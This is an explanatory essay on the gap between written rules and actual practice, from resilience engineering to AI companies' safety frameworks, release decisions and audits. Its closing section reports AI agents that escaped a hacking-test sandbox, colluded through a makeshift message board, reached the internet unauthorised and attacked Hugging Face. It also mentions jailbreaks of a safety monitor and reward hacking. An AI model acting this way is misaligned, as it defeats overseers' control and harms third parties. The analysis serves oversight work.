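# Work as imagined and work as done: written rules and actual practice in AI governance

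## The distinction, its origins and the dispute over it

Work as imagined and work as done are terms from safety research. Work as imagined is what people assume, explicitly or implicitly, about how their own or others' work is or should be done. Work as done is what people actually do, in a particular case or routinely, including their adjustments and trade-offs. Erik Hollnagel, a professor at the University of Southern Denmark, and other researchers in resilience engineering made the terms well known. Most of these researchers' examples come from air traffic control and hospitals. Resilience engineering is the branch of safety research that studies how organisations keep working when conditions differ from those planned for. The distinction is relevant to AI governance because companies and legislatures have written many rules for testing and releasing AI systems, and nobody can tell from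 the rules alone how closely they match what developers and users do.

### Four kinds of work

Two terms are too few for most real cases, because a manager's assumption about a job differs from the written procedure for it, and both differ from what the staff tell an inspector. Steven Shorrock, a psychologist who edited *HindSight*, the safety magazine of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, uses four terms in a passage that the blog Hodges' Model reprinted in *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019). The two he adds are work as prescribed, meaning work as set down in laws, policies, procedures and checklists, and work as disclosed, meaning work as people or organisations describe it to others, for example in interviews or published reports. The four usually overlap, but not completely.

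In HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), the urological surgeon Craig McIlhenny described an operating theatre with a laser, where all four kinds of work appear. The theatre must have a risk assessment and a written laser protection policy. A supervisor from a distant site, who does not know how the local team works, normally carries out the assessment when the hospital buys the laser, and nobody updates it afterwards. The policy is work as prescribed. The supervisor's picture of a team that follows it to the letter is work as imagined. Where the policy does not suit the way the team uses the laser, the team finds workarounds, which are work as done. When the supervisor visits, the staff say that everyone follows every rule, which is work as disclosed. This matches what the supervisor already imagined, so the supervisor leaves more confident but no better informed. McIlhenny adds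 that if there is an accident, the team will have to answer for it under the outdated rules.

*Whose Work is it Anyway?* (Shorrock, 2019), a talk to safety professionals, names several such mismatches. "Taboo" covers practice that people do not disclose and that usually no rule prescribes. "P.R. and subterfuge" covers accounts of work that differ from the work. "Defunct" covers rules that nobody follows. The talk also describes "congruence", where people do what the procedure prescribes, which is neither rare nor suspicious. Defunct rules can be very common, though. Carl Horsley, an intensive-care doctor, reported in HindSight that his organisation had 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines. About 28% were out of date, and nearly 19% had been opened fewer than five times, including the writers' own visits. Horsley wrote that organisations often create such documents to satisfy external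 agencies, and may bring them out after an incident to show that a policy existed.

### From French ergonomics to resilience engineering

The idea is older than its English name. André Ombredane, a neuropsychologist, and J.-M. Faverge, a statistician, worked at a French centre that selected adults for training courses, and they found that its aptitude tests did not match the characteristics of real work tasks. According to Daniellou (2005), *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, their book *L'analyse du travail* (Ombredane and Faverge, 1955) laid the foundations of French-speaking ergonomics. In his introduction, Ombredane tells the analyst of any job to ask what the task requires and how the people observed really meet those requirements.

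Jacques Leplat and Jean-Michel Hoc turned this distinction into a pair of definitions in 1983. *Tâche – Activité – Performance*, a teaching handout from the University of Nantes, quotes them. A task is a goal given under determined conditions, and activity is everything the person brings into play to respond to the task. These terms correspond most closely to work as prescribed and work as done. The term work as *imagined* shifted attention from the document to how the people who write it and rely on it picture the work.

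French writers disagree about who discovered the gap. Trinquet (2012), in *Qu'est-ce que le travail?*, credits two young ergonomists of the 1970s, Catherine Teiger and Jacques Duraffourg, who found that work as carried out always departed from work as prescribed. De Montmollin (1991) states the result most firmly in *Analysis and models of operators activities in complex natural life environments*, writing that studies of real operators overwhelmingly conclude that their activities never conform to the prescribed tasks, and that this holds perhaps especially for the successful ones. "Never" is a strong word for a body of case studies that de Montmollin himself calls a catalogue rather than a theory. He did not dismiss rules, however. He wrote that no industry survives without strong constraints on tasks, and that prescribed tasks can serve as guides, though not as dogma.

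In the early twentieth century, Frederick Taylor's scientific management split work into preparation by engineers and execution by workers. Taylor is usually blamed for this split, although he did study real work. Hollnagel (2014) noted in a lecture that scientific management introduced empirical methods for observing work as it took place, in order to prescribe a better way of doing it. The problem arose later, when managers treated the prescribed way as the standard and any departure from it as a loss of efficiency.

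Hollnagel recounts in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?* (2017) that the English terms were important in the first discussions of resilience engineering, which Sidney Dekker described in a 2006 chapter. Hollnagel's short article is also the clearest statement of what he thinks follows from the distinction.

### Hollnagel's argument

Hollnagel grants that people have to imagine work. Designers do it when they plan a tool, managers when they draw up a schedule, and investigators when they ask how a job should have gone before an accident. But how they imagine the work depends on the conditions they imagine it will take place under, which he calls the "World-as-Imagined". A procedure for a two-person job, for example, assumes that two people are there. Companies in a few highly regular industries, such as chip production and pharmaceuticals, can come close to guaranteeing the assumed conditions,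 at considerable cost, but those in most other industries, including aviation, cannot. Hollnagel concludes that prescribing precisely how work should be done is impossible in principle as well as in practice.

People correct their pictures of work mainly when the work is their own. Someone who plans a day in the morning knows by evening how well the plan worked, and can change either the plan or the work. Hollnagel calls this the egocentric case. In the allocentric case, one person imagines what others will do at another time and place. Procedure writers are mostly in this position. They are short of time, their information is late and incomplete, and they seldom see what happens to their procedures, so an error that someone planning their own day would correct by evening can last for years.

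When practice departs from the written rule, Hollnagel recommends that an organisation learn what shapes the work and find ways to keep its variation "within acceptable limits", which requires managers to spend time where the work happens. He argues that forcing practice to fit the rule fails because the rule assumes conditions that do not hold. Rewriting the rule to fit practice fails too, because conditions, demands and resources keep changing, and practice changes with them.

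The argument is good against detailed procedures but weaker against a rule that only forbids an outcome or sets a condition for going ahead, because such a rule depends on far fewer assumptions about the world than a list of steps does. The phrase "acceptable limits" also leaves a lot undecided. Somebody has to set the limits, and if that person is at a distance from the work, as is very likely, the limits are themselves a piece of work as imagined.

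Shorrock's version of the remedy is more practical and less wary of rewriting rules. The slides *Mind the Gap* (Shorrock, 2021) set out a cycle of understanding the work in its context, imagining changes and drafting a prototype procedure with the people who do the work, introducing the procedure in small steps, and testing it against practice. The cycle repeats until the gap is acceptable, and monitoring continues after that.

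### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel built a wider theory of safety management on this argument. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper for health care, defines Safety-I as the view that safety is a state where as few things as possible go wrong. Its method, "find and fix", is to look for the failed component, whether a machine, a procedure or a person, and then remove the cause or put up a barrier. On this view, things go right because people work as imagined, and variation in what they do is a hazard.

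Safety-II is the aim that as many things as possible go right. It is based on the claim that things usually go right because people adjust what they do to match conditions, and that the same adjustments occasionally cause failures. An organisation that studies only failures therefore studies a small and unrepresentative part of its work. A process that fails once in 10,000 times succeeds the other 9,999, but hardly anyone collects data on the successes. Hospitals fail far more often (the white paper puts harm to inpatients at a few percent, up to ten), but their successes still outnumber their failures.

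### The intensive-care study

Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel (2015) made the best-documented attempt to apply the distinction to a written rule before it takes effect, in *Where the rubber meets the road*. They took two draft guidelines, one from an intensive care unit in Denmark and one from a unit in regional Australia. Both drafts looked well written and ready for use. They then modelled each draft with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which Hollnagel had developed.

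FRAM breaks a process into functions, meaning the activities that make it up, and describes each function by six aspects. In the Australian guideline one function was to plan actions for the next day, and its aspects were roughly these:

| Aspect | What it means | In the Australian guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function or what it acts on | Staff meet |
| Output | What comes out of it | Actions for the next day, including whether the first heart operation may start at 07:00 |
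| Precondition | What must be in place first | A bed plan, a discharge plan and the number of nurses available |
| Resource | The people or materials it needs | The nurse unit manager, consultants, the nursing director and a representative of surgery |
| Control | What monitors or steers it | Capacity for unplanned admissions over 24 hours, and the priority of cases |
| Time | Time limits on it | Meeting at 16:00, answers due at 07:00 and 08:00 |

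The analyst then links the functions, since the output of one should be the input, precondition or some other aspect of another. Software marks the aspects that the guideline leaves incomplete. An output that no other function uses, or a precondition that no function supplies, is easier to spot in the diagram than in prose.

The Danish guideline covered moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward. Ward staff thought patients arrived too early, while intensive-care staff thought the ward prepared too little. Doctors and nurses from both units spent an hour and a half building a model of nine functions. The model showed that no function served the guideline's main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the move. It also showed that the discharge date, the care plan and the briefing of ward staff all depended on a joint meeting, called at short notice,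 of a doctor and a nurse from each unit. The clinicians judged the meeting unrealistic and looked for other solutions, and the two units later wrote a usable guideline together.

The Australian draft was meant to stop the hospital from cancelling planned operations at the last minute because of bed shortages. It put the unit in one of three states: green when it had spare beds, amber when it was nearly full, and red when it was full and planned surgery was cancelled. One researcher modelled the text and found 22 functions with few links between them. Several of the activities, especially in the red state, could not have been completed as written. The green state included no step for telling surgeons that extra beds were free, although finding room for planned surgery was part of the draft's purpose. After discussion with senior staff, the researchers added one function to update the traffic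 light on the central computer and two to inform surgery of spare capacity. They also merged meetings common to all three states. The revised model had 20 functions. Here too, a daily meeting turned out to need too many busy people at once, and the clinicians agreed to plan the beds another way.

The method found defects with few resources, before anyone had to work around them. Clay-Williams and colleagues credit much of this to the conversations, which the diagram only helped along. They report no effects on patients, and they had no comparison group that discussed the drafts without FRAM. It also matters for the theory that both guidelines were still drafts, so there was no work under them to observe. The clinicians compared a written procedure with their own expectations of how it would go, which were better informed but still a form of work as imagined.

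The study is also hard to reconcile with a later general account of the two concepts by two of its authors, Hollnagel and Clay-Williams. According to the study, clinicians' practice may have to change where a guideline rests on strong clinical evidence. In the later account, they write that the solution should never be to make practice comply with the imagined version. The earlier position is more sensible, because when trials show that a treatment works, the fact that a ward does something else is not a reason to favour the ward's practice.

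### Leveson's objection and the trouble with applying Safety-II

Nancy Leveson thinks the whole contrast rests on a straw man. She is an MIT professor with forty years in safety engineering, and she helped write the accident reports on the space shuttle Columbia and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least seventy years. She has never met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything, and engineers call the things they expect to miss "unknown unknowns". She points out that if risk assessment assumed perfect foresight, the risk would be zero and nobody would need to assess it. She also accuses Hollnagel of confusing workplace safety with the safety of engineered products and systems, two fields with different histories and methods.

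Her complaint, in Hollnagel's vocabulary (though she does not use it this way), is that he imagined engineers' work instead of looking at it. She is persuasive on aerospace and defence, and she quotes many passages in which Hollnagel attributes beliefs to engineers without a citation. But she allows that his description may fit a few organisations with the least sophisticated approaches. Hospitals are a reasonable candidate. The 2015 white paper says that patient-safety efforts borrowed simple cause-and-effect models from industry around 2000, and Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues (2022), in *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare*, agree that root cause analysis in health care has often oversimplified.

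Leveson calls Safety-II "a giant step backward" because it relies on the adaptability of human operators, whereas she argues that resilience has to be built into the system as a whole. The white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues proposes combining Safety-I and Safety-II rather than replacing engineering controls with good judgement. Organisations can keep many existing methods, but should also study what goes right. Leveson found much the same advice at the end of Hollnagel's 2014 book and was exasperated, because he had spent some 200 pages attacking the methods he then told people to keep. In practice, Leveson and Hollnagel are closer than their language suggests. They disagree mostly about where to direct limited money and attention, and Leveson fears that Safety-II will draw both away from methods that work.

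Verhagen and colleagues, who are sympathetic to Safety-II, find that its theory gives too little guidance on how to combine the two approaches. They suggest choosing the approach by type of work. Standard procedures and checklists suit repeatable, controllable processes, such as high-volume surgery in a specialised clinic. When large teams treat patients with several illnesses, extra barriers can add complexity and make things worse, so staff need clear goals and room to adjust.

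They also see a gap between describing work and improving it. FRAM can show where practice varies, but it offers little help with what to do next. Hollnagel's book on the method advises analysts to "dampen" variability that is getting out of control, but the familiar ways of doing that constrain behaviour, which is a return to Safety-I. Few studies design an intervention on Safety-II lines and then test it. It is also unclear how to measure success, since counting adverse events or breaches of protocol would judge Safety-II by the standard it was meant to replace. The intensive-care study lacked patient outcomes, and seven years later that was still typical of the field.

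### Useful adjustment or dangerous shortcut

Anyone who has to enforce a rule needs to know whether the distinction can help them tell a good departure from a bad one. Hollnagel's theory makes this hard by design. In an interview with PSNet, a US patient-safety site, he said that whatever happens, good or bad, happens in basically the same way. Clay-Williams and colleagues likewise say that people judge adjustments as "correct" or as "errors" in hindsight, according to how they turned out.

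The outcome is a poor basis for judging a departure from procedure. Alistair Hellewell, an anaesthetist writing in HindSight, describes patients who arrive with a ruptured abdominal aorta and will die unless surgeons stop the bleeding at once. Teams commonly streamline the standard safety steps. Investigators may reprimand staff for this deviation if the patient dies, but often nobody records it if the patient lives. In the same collection, the nurse Ken Spearpoint describes a deviation that practitioners themselves miss. During resuscitation after cardiac arrest, they almost always push too much air into the patient's lungs. Guidelines and training warn against this, and anaesthetists who are asked about it know that it does harm, but they do not notice themselves doing it.

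Both cases are gaps between rule and practice, and the distinction alone doesn't separate them. Hollnagel's imagined world helps to tell them apart. The aneurysm team was working in an emergency, and the standard procedures it cut short were designed for non-emergency work. The resuscitation guidelines were written for exactly the situation in which practitioners depart from them, so a mismatch of conditions doesn't excuse the extra air they give.

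A third case shows a limit of this test. Guidelines require staff to prepare an intravenous injection immediately before giving it. An anonymous pharmacist reports that staff on short-staffed wards sometimes prepare doses in advance to save time. Here too, the guideline assumes conditions that don't exist, in this case enough staff, but the hazard it guards against remains. Judging this practice requires knowing what the rule is for and how often early preparation causes harm, and comparing the rule with the practice reveals neither. Asking the staff will not always help either. The resuscitation problem was found by analysing observational data, because the people doing the work could not have disclosed it. The distinction is useful for finding departures worth examining, but deciding whether to permit them requires separate evidence about harm.

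### The terms applied to AI

Hollnagel and Shorrock developed these terms for hospitals and air traffic control, and applying them to AI companies extends their work. Laws such as California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prescribe work. So do frontier safety frameworks, the policies that AI companies publish on testing their most capable models and on the safeguards that test results require. System cards, which companies publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards, disclose work, and company risk reports serve a similar purpose. Work as done consists of daily decisions, such as which tests to run before a launch date, what to do about a worrying result, or how much access to give an AI agent. Work as imagined is what legislators, executives and the public suppose those decisions to be like. These categories can overlap, since a published framework prescribes work to a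 company's staff and also discloses it to outsiders. An outsider who has only the framework and the system card is in much the same position as the laser supervisor on a site visit, with a rule and an account of how people follow it.

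## AI companies' safety policies compared with their release decisions

Until January 2026, an AI company that departed from its own safety framework broke a promise but usually no law. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it, and forbids them from misleading the public about whether they do. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) summarises the law's definition of catastrophic risk as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

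The law leaves most of the content to the companies. It lists topics a framework must cover, including the risks of a company's internal use of its own models, but it sets no capability thresholds or minimum safeguards. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The legislature therefore required companies to prescribe their own work, and whether a company has broken the law depends on how it worded its framework. None of the companies, watchdogs and reviewers discussed below uses Hollnagel's terms, so applying those terms to what they did is an outside interpretation.

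### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework rates models in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and a "High" rating triggers safeguards. In cybersecurity, High means that a model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in this area, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

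OpenAI based the model's High rating on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, a set of real flaws in web applications, and simulated attacks on an emulated network. The model passed all three. It completed 80% of the scenarios on the emulated network, against 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was capable enough for that rating, but applied it because it could not rule out the possibility.

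The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. According to Nolan, the framework requires extra safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI had already responded in a note near the end of the system card. It wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed such safeguards. It said it had meant that they are needed when high cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including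 OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

The critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding or penalty seems to have followed by December 2026.

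If the critics' reading of the framework is right, it is hard to see how OpenAI complied. It had been monitoring internal use of its models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring did not protect against harm well enough for the formal safeguards report that internal deployment would require. If OpenAI's reading is right, the duty depended on long-range autonomy, for which the company had neither robust tests nor a threshold. It relied on substitutes, such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. A rule with an unmeasured condition is almost impossible to break when the company that wants to release the model also judges whether the condition is met, as OpenAI did here.

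OpenAI assumed that the model had a dangerous cybersecurity capability because it could not rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked the autonomy capability because it had no good test for it and no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been required under either reading of its policy.

This looks more like a breach than a case the rule left open, although a court might disagree. OpenAI's defence relies on what it meant the framework to require, which is work as imagined. SB 53 holds a company to what it published, and outsiders can't check an intention that the company first explained in the system card of the model it was releasing. Hollnagel's usual excuse for departing from a rule, that the rule assumed other conditions, doesn't help OpenAI either, because the rule was written for the release of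 a model with a High cybersecurity rating.

Other decisions in the same release did leave room for judgement. Outside testers spent 1,375 hours attacking a monitor attached to earlier models, not to GPT-5.3-Codex, and found six complete universal jailbreaks, meaning prompts that reliably defeat the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then built another in about ten hours of manual work. OpenAI judged its testers' findings "not blocking", promised to fix them, and concluded that it had sufficiently minimised the risk, partly because it expected to detect users who got through. "Sufficiently" is as open to interpretation as Hollnagel's "acceptable limits", and OpenAI decided what it meant in this case.

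### Breaches at xAI and Anthropic

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a safety policy in August 2025 and released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, almost immediately afterwards. The Information reported that the release violated the policy, according to the company's own documents. AI Lab Watch, a one-man watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, had noticed this, and Stein-Perlman accused xAI of trying to break the policy quietly. The policy was at most a few weeks old, so changed conditions are a poor explanation. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the breach had no consequences under it. It does show that outsiders can sometimes catch a gap by reading, when a company's rule and its account of a release contradict each other.

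Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported its own lapses. When it announced version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests. Some evaluations had also omitted standard prompting techniques that might have slightly improved the models' performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 also promised staff an anonymous way to report suspected noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, as well as protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about that officer to the board.

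A channel like this can reveal practices that no published document would contain, because the people who use it do the work. But it can reveal only what staff notice and are willing to report. The lapses that Anthropic published were mild, and outsiders can't know whether they were typical. Anthropic concluded that it needed to track compliance better and that the policy needed more flexibility, and later versions have a great deal of it.

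### Anthropic's changing policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, withdrew the central promise of earlier versions, that Anthropic would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of other companies from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic no longer commits to taking the latter alone. It also adds a roadmap of public goals for safety, which are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months.

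Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will then be enough.

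An obvious criticism is that Anthropic expected to miss its own standard and lowered it in advance. The point about evaluations is a fair answer to part of this, and it is close to Hollnagel's argument that nobody can write exact procedures for conditions they can't foresee. It justifies dropping a fixed list of tests, but not dropping the condition that risk be acceptable before the company goes ahead, because that condition doesn't depend on any particular test. Anthropic's only argument for dropping the condition is the one about competitors. That argument is serious, and a company that doubts it could keep a promise does better to say so beforehand than to break it. But any competitor could use the same argument, and accepting it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

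Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, was still the latest version in early November, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The main text is largely unchanged, but two of the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards are different:

| Threshold | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
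|---|---|---|
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | The model significantly helps, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | The model can stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, letting a well-resourced team make weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more |
| Automated research | A model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI |

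Some of these changes make the thresholds harder to reach, and others make them easier. The weapons threshold now requires a more capable model, but the damage can be smaller. The comparison with the fastest earlier period probably makes the research threshold harder to reach, but the words "or expects" allow it to apply before anyone has measured the doubling. A company trying to avoid the threshold would be unlikely to add those words. Anthropic's amended S-1, a filing for its planned share listing, stated on 10 November 2026 that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

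The policy has become looser about what Anthropic must do after this threshold is reached. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of internal AI development, alignment assessments, better testing of its safeguards, and Risk Reports with outside review. It doesn't include a pause. More demanding measures, such as security against the best-resourced attackers and controls that bind even the chief executive, are among the policy's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic has promised to follow those only where it is confident that competitors are doing the same. It also calls the policy voluntary and handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance framework, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

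Version 3.0 includes one safeguard against fitting the rules to practice, a statement that Anthropic will "strive to avoid" lowering its roadmap goals simply because it can't achieve them. Five versions in a few months are not suspicious in themselves, because Shorrock's cycle of testing a procedure against practice and revising it also involves frequent changes. But in that cycle people check each revision against the work, and an outsider who compares the text of versions 3.0 and 3.4 can't tell whether Anthropic did the same.

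### Scoring companies from public documents

A 2025 paper by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and gave points for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

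A zero there means that the company published nothing that earned a point, not that it leaves its weights unprotected. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in public. The study acknowledges that it measures what companies disclose, and it recommends that they disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos scored twelve companies' written frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 52%. Nearly all the frameworks lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and a stated capability level at which development would pause.

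These scores measure work as prescribed, and a company with a poor framework may still test its models carefully. But the missing limits matter because an outsider would need them to identify a breach. SB 53 may discourage companies from adding them. It penalises a company for breaking a commitment but not for leaving one out, so a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one.

Neither study could establish work as done, and sometimes the company itself doesn't know what was done. Anthropic promises in its policy to maintain the classifiers that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarises the company's 186-page report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Nobody could have found the gap by comparing the policy with what staff honestly believed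 they were doing to follow it.

### What METR could see

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with more access than the public gets. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

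Anthropic gave METR the private version of the August report and other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Much of the difference comes from the report having a public and a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to work out what one leading indicator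 meant for the pace of research, and arrived at a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The central estimate was below two, so the public sentence was not false, but it left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty matters because the policy's threshold is a doubling, and a small error in the estimate could change which side of it the company is on. Readers of the public report could not tell that anything was missing. METR could, because it had two accounts of the same work and the numbers behind one of them.

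METR also carried out a wider investigation between 12 August and 29 October, in which it saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and forecasts, and interviewed staff. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. One researcher described a change in daily work that no framework or system card would reveal. Colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, the researcher said, but with AI they now tried far more.

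METR's access was limited. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models to try for itself. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The agreement let METR say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR worked from records and interviews, which are still work as disclosed, although METR was a better-informed audience and had numbers to check them against.

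### The auditors of the White House Accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed dates for carrying out the Accord, a set of voluntary commitments they had signed in September. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

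The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, says the auditor's task is "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuing observation. The controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", and an auditor could check whether they work by reading logs of what the models did. But the published terms don't specify what auditors may see, whom they may question, or whether they may publish findings that a company dislikes.

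METR's reviews of Anthropic's August Risk Report show how much an auditor's access matters. A fortnight before its November reviews, METR published one of a different part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. For that review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they describe the result as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions. An auditor working on those terms would mostly be reading documents. An auditor with the access METR had in November could compare a company's claims with its data and its staff's accounts, but would still not see a release decision being made. The Accord requires neither level of access, so a company can hire an auditor and announce its timetable on 31 December, then adopt its minimum standards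 a month later, before the auditor has looked at any tests.

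## OpenAI's 2026 Hugging Face incident: a test environment as planned and as run

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools and without step-by-step instructions. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, with a detailed timeline of the agents' actions but less detail about what its staff did. No account of the incident uses Hollnagel's terms. Applying them means separating the plan's assumptions, what staff knew at the time and what they did.

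### The plan

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do, so it switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from hacking and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a walled-off virtual computer with no direct internet access, and could install software through one internal package service. OpenAI intended agents on separate tasks to have no contact. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox.

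The setup was somewhat circular, because OpenAI ran the test to find out how well the models could hack, but the sandbox was safe only if they couldn't hack well enough to leave it. OpenAI also had few other safeguards if the sandbox failed. It already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations.

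The plan also assumed that an agent would stop when it could not solve a task. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But the agents rarely gave up. They pooled their efforts on an improvised message board, where those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed.

These assumptions are easy to call foolish in hindsight, so evidence from before July counts for more. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contains some. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED about working there on what would happen when models could cheat their way through the infrastructure they run on. In April, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had escaped from a closed-off system after a researcher dared it to try. People in the industry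 could therefore imagine an escape, but they had less reason to expect hundreds of agents to cooperate in one that nobody had asked for.

### Late May

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in the package service asking other agents for a missing file. More notes followed, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet. Around then an internal team noticed an agent using the board and found several cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

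OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this or whom it told. The behaviour may have looked familiar, because models in training often find unintended ways to score well, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says most of these are simple shortcuts, such as looking up answers on public websites. A team that saw such shortcuts every week could reasonably have treated these as more shortcuts to patch. But OpenAI had set up the environment to prevent both unapproved internet access and contact between separate agents, so the team had evidence that it was not working as designed. Reporting that would have taken little effort. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

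### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The reasons for the OpenAI staff's decisions in May and June are unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The account of the earlier decisions therefore comes only from OpenAI.

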